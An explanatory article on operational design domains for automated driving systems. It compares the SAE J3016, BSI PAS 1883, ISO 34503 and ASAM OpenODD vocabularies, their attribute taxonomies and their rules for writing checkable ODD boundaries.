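# Operational design domain taxonomies in automated-driving standards

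## What is an operational design domain, and which standards describe it?

An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions for which engineers have designed a driving automation system, such as certain types of road, weather, traffic and times of day. A car that drives itself well on a dry motorway may do badly on a snowed-in village street, so buyers, insurers and regulators need to know where and when the system is meant to work.

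Four bodies have published documents on how to describe an operational design domain. SAE International is an association of engineers in the aerospace, automotive and commercial-vehicle industries. BSI is the British national standards body, ISO is the International Organization for Standardization, and ASAM is the Association for Standardization of Automation and Measuring Systems. To illustrate their vocabulary, suppose a manufacturer builds a feature that drives a car by itself on motorways, in daylight and dry weather, at up to 110 km/h. This section calls it the dry-motorway feature.

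### The driving task and the levels of automation

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), usually called J3016, defines the basic terms. It divides driving into three kinds of effort. Strategic effort is deciding whether, when and where to go. Tactical effort includes choosing a speed or deciding to overtake, and operational effort covers split-second corrections to steering and braking. The "dynamic driving task" consists of only the tactical and operational parts: steering, accelerating and braking, watching the road and responding to events on it, planning manoeuvres, and signalling. An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that together perform this entire task on a sustained basis. Automatic emergency braking does not count as sustained, because it acts for a moment and leaves the driver's job unchanged.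 Ordinary cruise control does not count either, because it does not respond to anything outside the car.

SAE International sorts features into six levels, according to which parts of the driving task the system performs and who or what responds when it cannot continue. Level 0 is driving without automation. At level 1 the system steers or controls speed, and at level 2 it does both, but a human driver supervises at both levels. Only levels 3 to 5 count as an ADS. A level 3 system performs the whole driving task but relies on a person who stays ready to take over. When it nears the edge of its ODD, or when something breaks, it alerts that person and can keep driving for at least several seconds. A level 4 system doesn't need such a person, because if nobody takes over, it brings the car to a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state, perhaps on the hard shoulder with the hazard lights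 on. So if rain sets in while the dry-motorway feature is driving, the occupant has to take over at level 3 but may be asleep at level 4, since the system can stop the car itself.

A level 5 system does what a level 4 system does, but without an ODD limit. SAE International's levels combine who does the driving and under what conditions into one scale, with level 5 reserved for systems that have no design restriction on place, weather or time. Such a system only has to handle conditions that a typically skilled human driver could manage in a conventional vehicle, within one region of the world, so it may pull over and wait out a white-out snowstorm, a flood or glare ice. A system able to drive on every road in the United States would still be level 5 if legal or commercial reasons kept it out of Canada. ISO 34503, *Road Vehicles* (2023), describes level 5 operation more loosely as "possible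 everywhere". The SAE definition is more careful, but it is harder to test a system against what a competent person could manage than against a list of conditions.

SAE International holds that an accurate description of any feature from level 1 to level 4 needs both its level and its ODD, and it warns against reading a higher level as a better system. Driverless airport shuttles, for example, have run at level 4 for decades on enclosed courses where barriers keep everything else out. A level 3 feature for open roads, mixed traffic and bad weather is much harder to build.

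### "Specifically designed to function"

The 2021 edition defines an ODD as the "operating conditions under which a given driving automation system or feature ...". The definition therefore covers the conditions a system is designed for, rather than all those in which it works. These conditions include, but are not limited to, environmental, geographical and time-of-day restrictions, and traffic or roadway characteristics that must be present or absent.

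Strictly, an ODD belongs to a feature rather than to a car. One car may have a traffic-jam feature and a parking feature, each with its own ODD. Each feature has exactly one ODD, however many variables it includes, and according to SAE International, the feature will operate as designed only when all the variables meet the design criteria at the same time. If a feature is designed for dry motorways in daylight, its ODD excludes dry city streets, wet motorways and dry motorways at midnight.

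The word "designed" refers to the manufacturer's intention, since the manufacturer determines the ODD. SAE International mentions in a footnote that non-technical considerations, such as revenue potential and risk management, may shape the ODD. The levels of driving automation also reflect the manufacturer's intention. Manufacturers assign them, and no complete set of tests could verify them. A feature designed for level 5 therefore remains level 5 even if it encounters a road it cannot handle.

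The same reasoning applies to the boundary of an ODD. If the dry-motorway feature crashes on a dry motorway at noon, the crash is evidence about how good the feature is, but that condition stays inside the ODD unless the manufacturer narrows it. Drizzle stays outside the ODD even if the feature turns out to cope well with it, because nobody designed the feature for drizzle. An ODD statement therefore doesn't prove that the feature is safe or describe everything the car can do.

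ISO's wording is less consistent on this point. The scope clause of its standard refers to conditions within which an ADS "is designed to function", which agrees with SAE, but the introduction refers to conditions in which it "can perform the dynamic driving task (DDT) safely". Read literally, the introduction would make every ODD a safety claim, which would be false if the car ever failed within its ODD. The scope clause's weaker wording is better because it matches the definition that ISO adopts by reference and leaves safety to be established by tests and argument.

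The "taxonomy" in J3016's title refers to the levels of driving automation, and the document contains no hierarchy of ODD attributes. On operating conditions, it has only the kinds of restriction in the definition, some further variables mentioned in passing (lighting, lane markings, roadside barriers, median strips) and a handful of examples. One is a vehicle confined to a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph. Another is a truck that carries parts from a sea port to a distribution centre 30 miles away, by a fixed route and only by day. SAE International explains that so many ODDs are possible, and so many features at each level, that the document goes into more detail on the roles of system and user. This lack of detail on ODDs leaves room for ambiguity, since two engineers could use "fair weather", which appears in several of the examples, to mean different amounts of rainfall.

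### The design, the place, the moment and the test

An attribute is a named property of the operating conditions whose value is either one of several options or a number in a range. For example, road type has "motorway" as one of its options, and rainfall rate is a number in millimetres per hour. A taxonomy is the hierarchy in which a standard arranges these attributes. It is like a blank form, and each ODD is a completed copy. The maker of a feature designed for dry motorways would enter "motorway" under road type and zero, or a small number, under rainfall rate.

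ISO adds two terms for the conditions a car actually meets. The target operational domain (TOD) consists of the conditions in the place where a system is to be deployed, including any it wasn't designed for. If the dry-motorway feature is intended for commuters on the M62 in northern England, its TOD includes rain, early winter dusk and roadworks. The current operational domain (COD) consists of the conditions around the vehicle at a given moment. It might include dry weather, a temperature of 11 °C and light traffic at 2:10, then rain at 2:20.

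If *O* is the set of conditions in the ODD, *T* is the set in the TOD and *c* is the current conditions, the feature is working within its design when *c* ∈ *O*. The set *T* \ *O* contains the conditions in the TOD that are not in the ODD, which the feature may meet without having been designed for them, and it is empty if *T* ⊆ *O*.

ISO is inconsistent about which set is usually larger. It describes the TOD as often a superset of the ODD, but a paragraph later describes the ODD as in general a superset of the TOD. This is probably because the TOD serves as both a description and a requirement. As a description of a real place, it will always contain things that no designer listed. As a requirement, such as one a city council sets when buying a shuttle service, it is what every bidder's ODD should cover. On the M62, neither set would contain the other, because the TOD includes rain, which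 the ODD excludes, and the ODD might well admit summer heat that northern England hardly ever has. Safety depends on *T* \ *O*, the conditions in the TOD that fall outside the ODD. ISO grants that in practice no ODD definition covers everything in a TOD, so it asks for an objective boundary between the two and for fallback manoeuvres when the car crosses it.

Road conditions can change quickly, and SAE International does not count every brief departure from the ODD's conditions as an exit. In one of its examples, a level 3 feature that requires clearly visible lane lines keeps driving through a short stretch where they are worn, with the help of a digital map or the vehicle ahead. When the lines later disappear for longer, the feature asks the user to take over.

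None of these three domains specifies what particular road users do. An ODD may admit dense traffic, but it doesn't describe a van that cuts in 15 metres ahead and brakes. That belongs to a scenario, which combines part of the operating conditions with what the road users in it do over time. One stretch of dry motorway by day can be the setting for any number of scenarios. In ISO's procedure, testers first analyse the ODD to create a set of test scenarios and then choose behaviours from a library, including undesirable ones. Testers also use the ODD to sort scenarios into those inside it, outside it and at its boundary. Scenarios outside the ODD are worth testing too. For example, testers can try to activate the dry-motorway feature on a wet track to check whether it stays off.

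A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in stated conditions. ISO names organisations that develop safety cases as users of its standard, particularly those running trials, tests and commercial deployments. The ODD supplies the stated conditions, but the argument and evidence have to come from elsewhere. For the dry-motorway feature, they would have to show that the car drives acceptably while the road is dry and hands over or stops acceptably when it starts to rain.

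### How the four documents fit together

The first version of SAE International's J3016, issued in January 2014, used the term "driving mode". SAE International later replaced it with "operational design domain" because it considered the older term imprecise and found that it left out many of the conditions that matter. The definition of "operational design domain" has the same wording in the June 2018 and 2021 editions of J3016. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), an entry in its online vocabulary, takes its definition from the 2018 edition.

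The entry also has a note referring readers to PAS 1883 for further information. BSI added the note in June 2020 and published PAS 1883, *Operational design domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)*, as a fast-track standard on 31 August 2020. PAS 1883 was the first standard taxonomy of operating conditions. The division into scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements comes from it, although people sometimes credit J3016.

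ISO 34503 followed in August 2023, with the same three headings and with rules for how to write an ODD down. BSI (2025) explains that the international standard drew on PAS 1883, which left the British document partly redundant. BSI withdrew it on 25 March 2025 and replaced it with a guide to ISO 34503, which adds examples, says more about the grammar of ODD statements, and omits the material that ISO had superseded. Because the guide kept the old number, "PAS 1883" refers to the original specification in a paper from 2022 but probably to the guide in a paper from 2026.

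ASAM (2025) released OpenODD 1.0.0 on 3 April 2025, nine days after the withdrawal. ISO had listed it as in development two years earlier. It supplies a data model and exchange formats so that one company's software can read an ODD written by another. Contributors include Volkswagen, Bosch, the Met Office and the University of Warwick. OpenODD has a wider scope than ISO 34503, which applies mainly to levels 3 and 4. OpenODD also covers driver assistance and can represent a TOD or a COD as well as an ODD.

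J3016 has changed since 2021. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), dated September, adds plain-language labels for the levels. Levels 3 and 4 are labelled as automated driving "under defined conditions", meaning within the ODD, and level 5 as automated driving under all conditions in which humans can drive. SAE International cautions that the labels are not the definitions. The scope now also includes a note that the document "is not a safety standard".

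This revision does not change the basic definitions in ISO 34503, which come from ISO and SAE International's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), a technical equivalent of the 2021 edition of J3016. ISO has marked that document for revision, but until a new edition replaces it, ISO 34503 will still use the 2021 wording.

| Document | What it supplies | Who it is for | Status in December 2026 |
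|---|---|---|---|
| J3016 (SAE International) | The definition of an ODD; the levels | Engineers, lawyers, lawmakers, the media | Current edition September 2026 |
| PAS 1883 (BSI) | In 2020 the first standard taxonomy; since 2025 guidance on ISO 34503 | People who write ODD descriptions; also insurers, regulators, service providers and governments | 2020 edition withdrawn; 2025 guide in its place |
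| ISO 34503 (ISO) | The international taxonomy and rules for writing an ODD | Makers of level 3 and 4 systems and organisations building safety cases; also insurers, regulators and governments | First edition, August 2023 |
| OpenODD (ASAM) | A data model and exchange formats | Developers, test and simulation engineers, people preparing approval documents | Version 1.0.0, April 2025 |

The documents also differ in their requirements. J3016 imposes none, and SAE International objects to calling a feature "non-compliant" or "unsafe" because it does not fit the definition of a given level. ISO 34503 contains requirements for how the ODD is described. A developer who follows it must write the ODD from the taxonomy, in the prescribed format, and must specify which attributes inform the tests. The standard does not cover test procedures for the individual attributes or requirements for monitoring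 them on the road, so a manufacturer could describe the dry-motorway feature in full conformity with it before the car had been driven.

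## How do PAS 1883 and ISO 34503 divide up the driving environment?

The maker of the dry-motorway feature writes its ODD by working through the hierarchy of attributes in PAS 1883 or ISO 34503. The hierarchy has three headings, which split into twelve branches: scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements. BSI defines scenery as the parts of the surroundings that cannot move, such as roads and traffic lights, and dynamic elements as those that can, including the automated vehicle itself. Environmental conditions are the weather and the state of the atmosphere.

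| Heading | Branch in PAS 1883:2020 | Main attributes in PAS 1883:2020 | Title in ISO 34503:2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Zones | Geo-fenced areas, traffic management zones, school zones, regions or states, interference zones | Zones |
| | Drivable area | Type, geometry, lanes, signs, edge, surface | Drivable area |
| | Junctions | Five kinds of roundabout, five kinds of intersection | Junctions |
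| | Special structures | Access control, bridges, pedestrian crossings, rail crossings, tunnels, toll plazas | Special structures |
| | Fixed road structures | Buildings, street lights, street furniture, vegetation | Basic road structures |
| | Temporary road structures | Detours, refuse collection, road works, road signage | Temporary drivable area structures |
| Environmental conditions | Weather | Wind, rainfall, snowfall | Weather (with ambient air temperature added) |
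| | Particulates | Marine particles, mist and fog, sand and dust, smoke and pollution, volcanic ash | Particulates |
| | Illumination | Day, night or low light, cloudiness, artificial light | Illumination |
| | Connectivity | Communication, positioning | Connectivity |
| Dynamic elements | Traffic | Density, volume, flow rate, agent type, special vehicles | Traffic agents |
| | Subject vehicle | Speed; optionally routes and manoeuvres | Subject vehicle |

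The thresholds that follow are BSI's from 2020, and ISO's may differ.

*Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (2024) objects to calling either hierarchy an "ODD taxonomy" because the attributes describe an operational domain, which is any set of operating conditions, whether or not anyone has designed a vehicle for them. If *A*₁, …, *A*ₙ are the sets of values that the attributes can take, the hierarchy covers every combination in *A*₁ × … × *A*ₙ, and an ODD is the subset *O* that a manufacturer selects. The objection is correct, and it explains why there are entries for volcanic ash and hurricane-force wind, which few manufacturers will want to include in an ODD.

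### Scenery

Zones are areas with special rules or conditions, such as school zones and "interference zones", where dense foliage or tall buildings weaken a positioning signal. The next branch is called "drivable area" rather than "road" because some low-speed shuttles run on pedestrian paths and in shared spaces. BSI says there are five types of drivable area but lists seven: motorways, radial roads (British A-roads), distributor roads (B-roads), minor roads, slip roads, parking and shared space. Each road type also needs a speed limit.

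Engineers disagree about how much can be inferred from a road type. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group whose members included Ford, Toyota and Uber's self-driving unit, published a lexicon of ODD terms four months before PAS 1883. AVSC (2020) considers road classes subjective and inconsistently applied, and recommends that developers map the actual routes instead. *A new Taxonomy for Automated Driving* (2024), by contrast, assumes that a system able to drive on a given type of road can also handle the markings, edges, signs and surfaces usual for that type. AVSC's advice is sound for the vehicles it was written for, managed level 4 fleets that may never leave one city. It would not help the maker of the dry-motorway feature, whose customers may drive on any motorway in the country. BSI's approach suits that maker better because it records the road type, and lanes,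 edges and surfaces separately.

Geometry describes the road in three planes: straight or curved, flat or sloping, and the cross-section (divided or not, with or without pavements and barriers). The measure for a curve is its radius. BSI's sample ODD allows a "radius of curvature [< 1/500 m]", which taken literally is a bend with a radius under two millimetres. BSI presumably meant curvature, the reciprocal of radius, which would allow bends with a radius of more than 500 metres. A person will guess this, but software checking a map against the ODD would reject every curve.

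The lane attributes are width, marking, type, number and direction of travel. The same sample requires lanes at least 3.7 metres wide. AVSC gives 12 feet (3.66 metres) as the predominant width on busy, fast American roads, so a lane of that width would be four centimetres too narrow. The 3.7-metre limit may be 12 feet rounded up.

BSI sorts signs by purpose (information, regulation or warning), by whether their message can change, and by whether they are permanent. The edge of the drivable area may be a painted line, a shoulder (paved, gravel or grass), a solid barrier, or nothing. BSI classifies the surface by its material (loose, segmented or uniform), its damage (cracks, potholes, ruts or swells), and conditions such as ice, flooding, standing water, leaves and mirages, which can confuse sensors by reflection.

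Junctions are either roundabouts or intersections. BSI lists five kinds of roundabout, from mini to large, each with or without traffic lights. It also lists five kinds of intersection, such as T-junctions and crossroads, but does not divide these by whether they have traffic lights. A developer may write an ODD at any level of detail, but an entry at a higher level commits the developer to everything below it. For example, a developer who enters "roundabouts" commits to all ten combinations.

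### Weather and light

Engineers can agree on what "windy" means only if they share a unit and a method of measurement. For wind, BSI requires an average speed in metres per second over a stated interval, preferably two to ten minutes, and a gust value, which is the peak of a three-second rolling average. The gust value matters because a ten-minute average of 12 m/s could include a gust of 20 m/s that pushes a van towards the next lane. Developers may use the Beaufort scale, on which a strong breeze runs from 10.8 to 13.8 m/s and a gale from 17.2 to 20.7 m/s. Those speeds apply 10 metres above open, flat ground, so they only approximate the wind at the height of a car.

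BSI grades snowfall by visibility when snow alone limits the view. Light snow leaves visibility above 1 km, moderate snow between 0.5 and 1 km, and heavy snow below 0.5 km. BSI does not grade by snowfall rate because, it says, rates are hard to measure and the harm may depend more on how fast snow builds up on surfaces. AVSC uses the same two visibility thresholds.

BSI notes that visibility in fog and dust applies directly only to sensors that work at wavelengths people can see, such as cameras. For fog, it suggests using the meteorological optical range, the distance over which air reduces the light from a standard lamp to 5%. If light fades exponentially at a rate *k* per metre, then e^(−*kV*) = 0.05, so the range *V* is about 3/*k*. Fog with a range of 100 metres therefore has a *k* of about 0.03 per metre. Radar would need a separate figure because it works at far longer wavelengths.

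BSI counts illumination above 2,000 lux as day and below 1 lux as night, and calls everything in between low ambient light. In AVSC's list of typical outdoor light levels, full daylight is 10,752 lux and an overcast day is 1,075. These figures are rough, each about a tenth of the one before, but they suggest that many overcast afternoons would not count as day. BSI puts low ambient light in the same class as night, so a strict reader could conclude that the daylight-only dry-motorway feature must switch off at noon under heavy cloud.

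Daytime entries also include the sun's height and its position relative to the car (in front, behind or to either side). Unlike rainfall, this position changes whenever the car turns.

### Why a rainfall figure needs a time and an area

BSI offers five bands for rainfall: light (below 2.5 mm/h), moderate (2.5 to 7.6), heavy (7.6 to 50), violent (50 to 100) and cloudburst (above 100). It also requires any stated rainfall intensity to include the time interval and spatial scale of the measurement, because rain can vary within seconds and over tens of metres, so the average depends heavily on both.

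If rain falls at 120 mm/h for one minute and the rest of the hour is dry, the total is 2 mm. A gauge that reports every minute records a cloudburst, while one that reports hourly records 2 mm/h, which is light rain. Averaging over an area has the same effect. If a shower of 60 mm/h covers a tenth of a weather-radar pixel and the rest is dry, the pixel averages 6 mm/h, which is moderate rain, although any car under the shower is in violent rain.

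A limit of 7.6 mm/h is therefore much stricter as a one-minute average than as an hourly one. The one-minute average is closer to the rain the car's sensors are exposed to, but hourly figures are easier to find in weather records, which makes them tempting to use when estimating how often a limit will be exceeded. BSI adds that the mix of drop sizes may also matter, and suggests noting whether the rain comes from a broad weather front, showers or hills that force moist air upwards.

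BSI's own sample ODD in PAS 1883, for the Capri project's off-road trial in London's Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park, falls short of the requirement. It allows rainfall "up to 10 mm/h" with no interval or area, and wind "up to 15 m/s" without stating whether this is an average or a gust. Two testers could follow the sample and still disagree about whether the shuttle should have stopped. The 2025 guide was meant to help. Its scope, given in BSI's *PAS 1883 Operational design domain*, includes detailed examples of how to describe wind and rainfall in space and time.

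AVSC uses such labels more loosely. If an ODD permits "moderate rain", the label stands in for the amount of blockage the sensors can tolerate and gives the public a reasonable idea of when the service will run. The vehicle need not measure rainfall as it drives. The label is enough for a passenger deciding whether to book a ride, but test engineers need BSI's version because they cannot check a proxy for sensor blockage against a rain gauge.

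### Traffic and the vehicle itself

Traffic, which includes parked cars, has five attributes: the density of road users, the volume of traffic, its flow rate, the types of road user, and the presence of special vehicles such as ambulances. The types include animals and vulnerable road users, meaning people such as pedestrians, cyclists and horse riders who are more easily injured than someone in a car.

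This branch is much less precise than the weather branch. BSI gives no units or bands for traffic density, volume or flow rate. It defines "heavy rain" numerically, but an ODD that excludes "heavy traffic" is ambiguous unless its writer supplies a figure, such as vehicles per kilometre of lane.

The subject vehicle is the automated vehicle under discussion. BSI requires its speed as an attribute and allows developers to add fixed routes and manoeuvres such as changing lanes or turning right. ASAM's concept paper for OpenODD is more selective, including only some dynamic elements in an ODD, mainly the vehicle's intended speed and the types of road user in the traffic.

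### What ISO changed

ISO 34503 kept nearly all the branches of PAS 1883. The clearest addition is air temperature. PAS 1883 mentions it only in a note at the end of the clause on illumination, which lists it with humidity, hail and solar flares among the things a developer may take into account. ISO 34503 gives it its own clause. The 2022 draft made temperature a separate branch alongside weather, but the published standard moved it into the weather branch, ahead of wind, rainfall and snowfall.

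ISO also corrected BSI's definition of environmental conditions. BSI defined them as "weather and other atmospheric conditions" but listed connectivity among them, although a 5G signal is neither. The 2022 draft of ISO 34503 added connectivity to the definition in brackets, and the final text also includes any other conditions of the environment that are not scenery. FAME's *Environmental condition* (2025), an entry in a European glossary of automated driving, adopts the final wording. This wording covers connectivity, but only by making the category a catch-all. Read literally, it would even include traffic, which is a condition of the environment but not scenery.

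Under another of ISO's definitions, scenery need not be static. Traffic lights change and some bridges open, but both are scenery because they stay in place. ISO defines a traffic agent as "anyone who uses a road", where the road includes the pavement and nearby spaces. That wording fits a deer less well than BSI's list of agent types, which includes animals.

*Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) shows some of the finer changes between BSI's taxonomy and ISO's. It rewrites ISO's taxonomy in Pkl, a configuration language from Apple. The Pkl version has four states of lane marking (clear, blurred, absent and temporary) and a "shared lane" type. BSI had listed lane marking without any states, and had no shared lanes. Skoglund and colleagues warn that their version may contain errors or omissions, so it is good evidence of how engineers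 read the standard but weaker evidence of its exact text.

ISO's rules for writing an ODD cover how to make one attribute depend on another. ISO also added an annex on "operational design conditions", which extends the description to matters inside the vehicle. The annex is informative, so it imposes no requirements.

### Overlaps and awkward placements

Classes are useful for counting tests or kilometres only if each value belongs to exactly one of them. BSI's cloud bands overlap. Meteorologists measure cloud cover in oktas, or eighths of the sky, and BSI lists a clear sky as 0–1 oktas and "few clouds" as 1–2, so one okta is both clear and partly cloudy. BSI also defines a clear sky in words, as one with no cloud that could even partly hide the sun, which suggests that one okta should count as partly cloudy. The rainfall bands share edges too, since exactly 50 mm/h is both heavy and violent,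 but few readings will be exactly 50 mm/h. Cloud cover comes in whole oktas, so a reading of one is common. AVSC's sky classes also share all their edges. An easy fix is to include the lower edge of each band and exclude the upper one.

Confusion is more likely when two vocabularies define the same word differently. AVSC and BSI both start heavy rain at 7.6 mm/h, but BSI's category ends at 50 mm/h, while AVSC's has no upper limit. If an American developer allows "heavy rain" in AVSC's sense and a British test team uses BSI's definition, the team will never test the violent rain and cloudbursts that the developer has declared acceptable. BSI's bands are optional, so even two developers who follow PAS 1883 may differ. Giving the rainfall rate in millimetres per hour, with its interval and area, avoids the problem.

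One physical cause can also fall into several branches. For example, tall buildings can block a satellite signal. BSI lists the buildings under fixed road structures, the street where the signal fades under interference zones, and interference itself as a possible sub-attribute of connectivity. A developer who excludes only one of these may appear to allow the others. Street lights are also listed twice, as structures and as artificial illumination, but this duplication is reasonable because the lamp posts are still there by day, when the lights are off.

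Connectivity is an awkward fit because, unlike rain, a lost mobile signal affects only the vehicles that use it. BSI makes the entry compulsory only if the system needs a connection to drive safely.

The vehicle's own speed is also an awkward attribute, because the system controls it, whereas most attributes describe what happens to the car. When rain exceeds the limit in the ODD, the system has to hand over or stop, but when speed exceeds the limit, it can slow down. Speed is still worth including, because fog that is harmless at 20 km/h may be dangerous at 110 km/h. It would be clearer to treat speed as a limit on the system's behaviour, tied to the other conditions.

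BSI also says that environmental conditions can affect every function of an automated vehicle and are among the biggest obstacles to deployment, then notes that all attributes have equal importance. The two remarks are compatible if "equal importance" means only that developers should not skip attributes because they seem minor. That is sensible for a generic taxonomy, because its writers cannot know which vehicle it will be used to describe. Equal importance would make no sense as a risk weighting, because it would give mirages the same weight as pedestrians.

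### Other ways to divide the same road

Several groups have given separate headings to items that fit poorly under BSI's three. *A Framework for Automated Driving System Testable Cases and Scenarios* (2018), written by Thorn, Kimmel and Chaka for the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), proposed six categories: physical infrastructure, operational constraints, objects, connectivity, environmental conditions and zones. AVSC borrowed from that report and settled on seven: weather, road surface conditions, roadway infrastructure, operational constraints, road users, non-static roadside objects, and connectivity. Its operational constraints include rush hour and hours of service, which a user of PAS 1883 would have to express through traffic density and daylight. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) describes a later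 scheme by Mendiboure and colleagues, who compared existing taxonomies and merged them into six categories. Two of these are digital infrastructure and vehicle capabilities, the items that BSI's headings don't accommodate well.

German researchers developed a different scheme for describing scenarios. It began with four layers and gained a fifth and a sixth through PEGASUS, a research project on motorway driving. *6-Layer Model for a Structured Description and Categorization of Urban Traffic* (Scholtes, Westhofen and colleagues, 2020) extended it to cities and added rules for borderline cases, because earlier versions had put the same items in different layers. Layer 1 holds roads, signs and traffic lights, and layer 2 holds roadside structures. Layer 3 covers temporary changes to the first two, layer 4 dynamic objects, layer 5 environmental conditions and layer 6 digital information.

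| Item | PAS 1883:2020 | AVSC lexicon | Six-layer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wet road | Scenery (surface) | Road surface conditions | Layer 5, environmental conditions |
| Mobile network coverage | Environmental conditions (connectivity) | Connectivity | Layer 6, digital information |
| Road works | Scenery (temporary structures) | Operational constraints (dynamic zones) | Layer 3, temporary changes |
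| Dustbin at the kerb | No clear place | Non-static roadside objects | Layer 4, dynamic objects |
| Traffic lights | Scenery | Roadway infrastructure | Layer 1 for the equipment, layer 6 for the colour showing |

BSI classifies things mainly by whether they can move, while Scholtes and colleagues classify them by whether they change during the scenario. Scholtes and colleagues put a standing tree in layer 2, a tree lying across the road in layer 3, and a falling tree in layer 4. Snow that covers a lane marking throughout the scenario is a layer 3 change, but if the marking disappears during the scenario, the change belongs in layer 4. Scholtes and colleagues could not find a good upper limit for "temporary". German rules variously suggested one day, three months and more than 180 days, so they left the decision to the user. BSI sets no limit either.

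*ODD-Centric Contextual Sensitivity Analysis Applied To A Non-Linear Vehicle Dynamics Model* (2023) describes the three headings as consistent with the five- and six-layer models. The broad outlines do match, but the schemes differ on whether a wet road belongs with scenery or weather. A road can stay wet long after the rain ends, which is a reason to list its condition separately under scenery. Grouping it with weather makes sense because rain and wet roads usually occur together, and someone who varies them independently will produce tests with a downpour on a dry open road. The layers also depend on a scenario having a beginning and an end, which an ODD does not have. A developer who stores scenarios by layer and writes the ODD with ISO's headings therefore needs an explicit translation between them, or they will look for wet-road scenarios in the wrong place.

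## How does a list of attributes become a boundary that can be checked?

A completed list of attributes works as a boundary only if the attributes do not depend on each other. For the dry-motorway feature, an engineer can check the road type, time of day, rainfall and speed one at a time. Many features are less simple, and BSI warns that a checklist may fail to capture a dependency such as a rule that the system may use motorways only when there is no rain.

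A checklist admits every combination of the values a developer ticks. If *S*ᵢ is the set of values ticked for attribute *i*, the checklist admits *S*₁ × … × *S*ₙ. Suppose a feature can use A-roads in any weather but motorways only in the dry. Its developer has to tick "motorway", "A-road", "dry" and "rain" to cover every permitted combination, but those ticks also admit motorways in rain. The developer could untick "rain", which would also exclude A-roads in rain, or fill in a separate checklist for each type of road. Separate checklists are manageable for one dependency, but each further dependency can double their number, whereas a rule such as "no motorways in rain" takes one line.

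### Inclusions, exclusions and conditions

PAS 1883 left the format of an ODD out of its scope. Clause 12 of ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023) covers the format and provides for three kinds of statement. An inclusion puts a value inside the ODD, an exclusion puts it outside, and a conditional statement makes the permitted values of one attribute depend on another. BSI's sample ODD, in an annex to PAS 1883, contains all three. It allows motorways, A-roads and B-roads, rules out minor roads, and ends with a conditional statement: "In rainfall we do not allow [motorways]."

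A conditional statement can also tighten a limit. BSI's example lowers the top speed from 70 mph in the dry to 40 mph in rain. ISO's draft standard (2022) kept the numbers but changed the unit to km/h. The draft also requires developers to define such relationships in the prescribed format, which BSI had made optional.

Of the two conditional rules, the speed rule is easier to obey when rain starts, because the system can slow down. The motorway rule is harder to obey because the next exit may be miles away, so the system has to hand over control or stop. If a lower speed is enough to make a wet motorway manageable, the speed rule is better.

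Any rule has to give a yes or a no for every situation. ASAM's concept paper for OpenODD requires this even for conditions that people would naturally call uncertain or fuzzy. The boundary may involve time as well as quantity. The ISO draft mentions an ODD that permits up to two minutes of heavy rain. Such a rule would specify in advance how to treat the kind of brief departure that SAE International handles only by example. To check it, the software needs a record of the last few minutes as well as the current reading.

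### A worked example

Suppose a manufacturer adapts BSI's sample for a "main-road feature". Its ODD allows motorways and A-roads with at least two lanes, each at least 3.7 metres wide. It allows rainfall, but not on motorways. Let *r* be the road type, *n* the number of lanes, *w* the lane width in metres and *p* the rainfall in mm/h, averaged over one minute at a gauge beside the road. The conditions are inside the ODD when

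(*r* = motorway or *r* = A-road) and *n* ≥ 2 and *w* ≥ 3.7 and not (*r* = motorway and *p* > 0).

In this example, rain is falling at 5 mm/h, which is moderate in BSI's bands. An A-road with two lanes, each 3.7 metres wide, meets the conditions on road type, number of lanes and width. The exclusion doesn't apply because the road isn't a motorway, so the A-road is inside the ODD. A motorway with three lanes of the same width meets the same conditions, but the exclusion applies, so the motorway is outside the ODD.

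When the gauge returns to zero, the motorway is inside the ODD again, although its surface may stay wet for some time. If the designers were worried about grip or spray, they should have used BSI's separate entry for a wet road. A precise rule makes such mistakes easier to find but doesn't prevent them.

### What a parent attribute commits the developer to

The formula also allows an A-road in 120 mm/h of rain, which is a cloudburst. BSI's rule is that a higher-level entry commits the developer to everything below it, so "rainfall" covers everything from drizzle to cloudbursts. ISO 34503 has a similar rule. The 2022 draft adds that if a system can handle only light rain, below 2.5 mm/h, its ODD must specify that limit.

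This rule prevents a developer from advertising a broad term and then claiming, after an accident, that it was never meant to include the extreme cases. Exclusions pass down the hierarchy in the same way. In ASAM's concept paper, a developer who excludes junctions excludes every type of junction.

The conditions a parent attribute covers depend on the taxonomy. BSI's PAS 1883 lists fog under particulates, so a developer who uses its terms to allow "all weather" has not allowed fog. A small example taxonomy from ASAM lists fog under weather, with sun, rain and snow, so the same words would allow it. An ODD therefore needs to name the taxonomy it uses.

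Developers may also add attributes. The ISO draft requires them to put each addition at the correct level and justify the choice, because the placement can change the ODD. For example, BSI mentions freezing rain as something developers may take into account but doesn't place it in the hierarchy. If the maker of the main-road feature adds it under rainfall, the feature must then be able to drive on A-roads in freezing rain.

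### Conditions the ODD does not mention

The main-road ODD has no entry for fog, so whether fog is inside it depends on the mode of the definition. Anything the ODD does not mention is outside it in restrictive mode and inside it in permissive mode. Both versions in the table are assumed to have the same suitable entries for surface, light, traffic and so on.

| Conditions | Restrictive mode | Permissive mode |
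|---|---|---|
| A-road, rain at 5 mm/h, no fog | Inside | Inside |
| Motorway, rain at 5 mm/h, no fog | Outside | Outside |
| A-road, no rain, fog | Outside | Inside |
| Motorway, no rain, fog | Outside | Inside |

ASAM recommends restrictive mode as the general setting, citing *Design considerations for ODD ontology* (2021) by Connected Places Catapult, a British innovation centre. The centre argues that the real world may contain conditions that the taxonomy lacks. The status of these conditions is unclear in permissive mode, but in restrictive mode they are clearly outside the ODD. This agrees with SAE International's definition of an ODD, since nobody can have "specifically designed" a system for something unforeseen.

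ASAM's version of the distinction is narrower, covering only attributes that are in the taxonomy but not in the ODD. The difference matters to programmers because software cannot rule out a condition it has no field for. If neither the taxonomy nor the car's description of its surroundings has an entry for wildfire smoke, the automatic check will return "inside" even though a restrictive ODD excludes smoke in principle.

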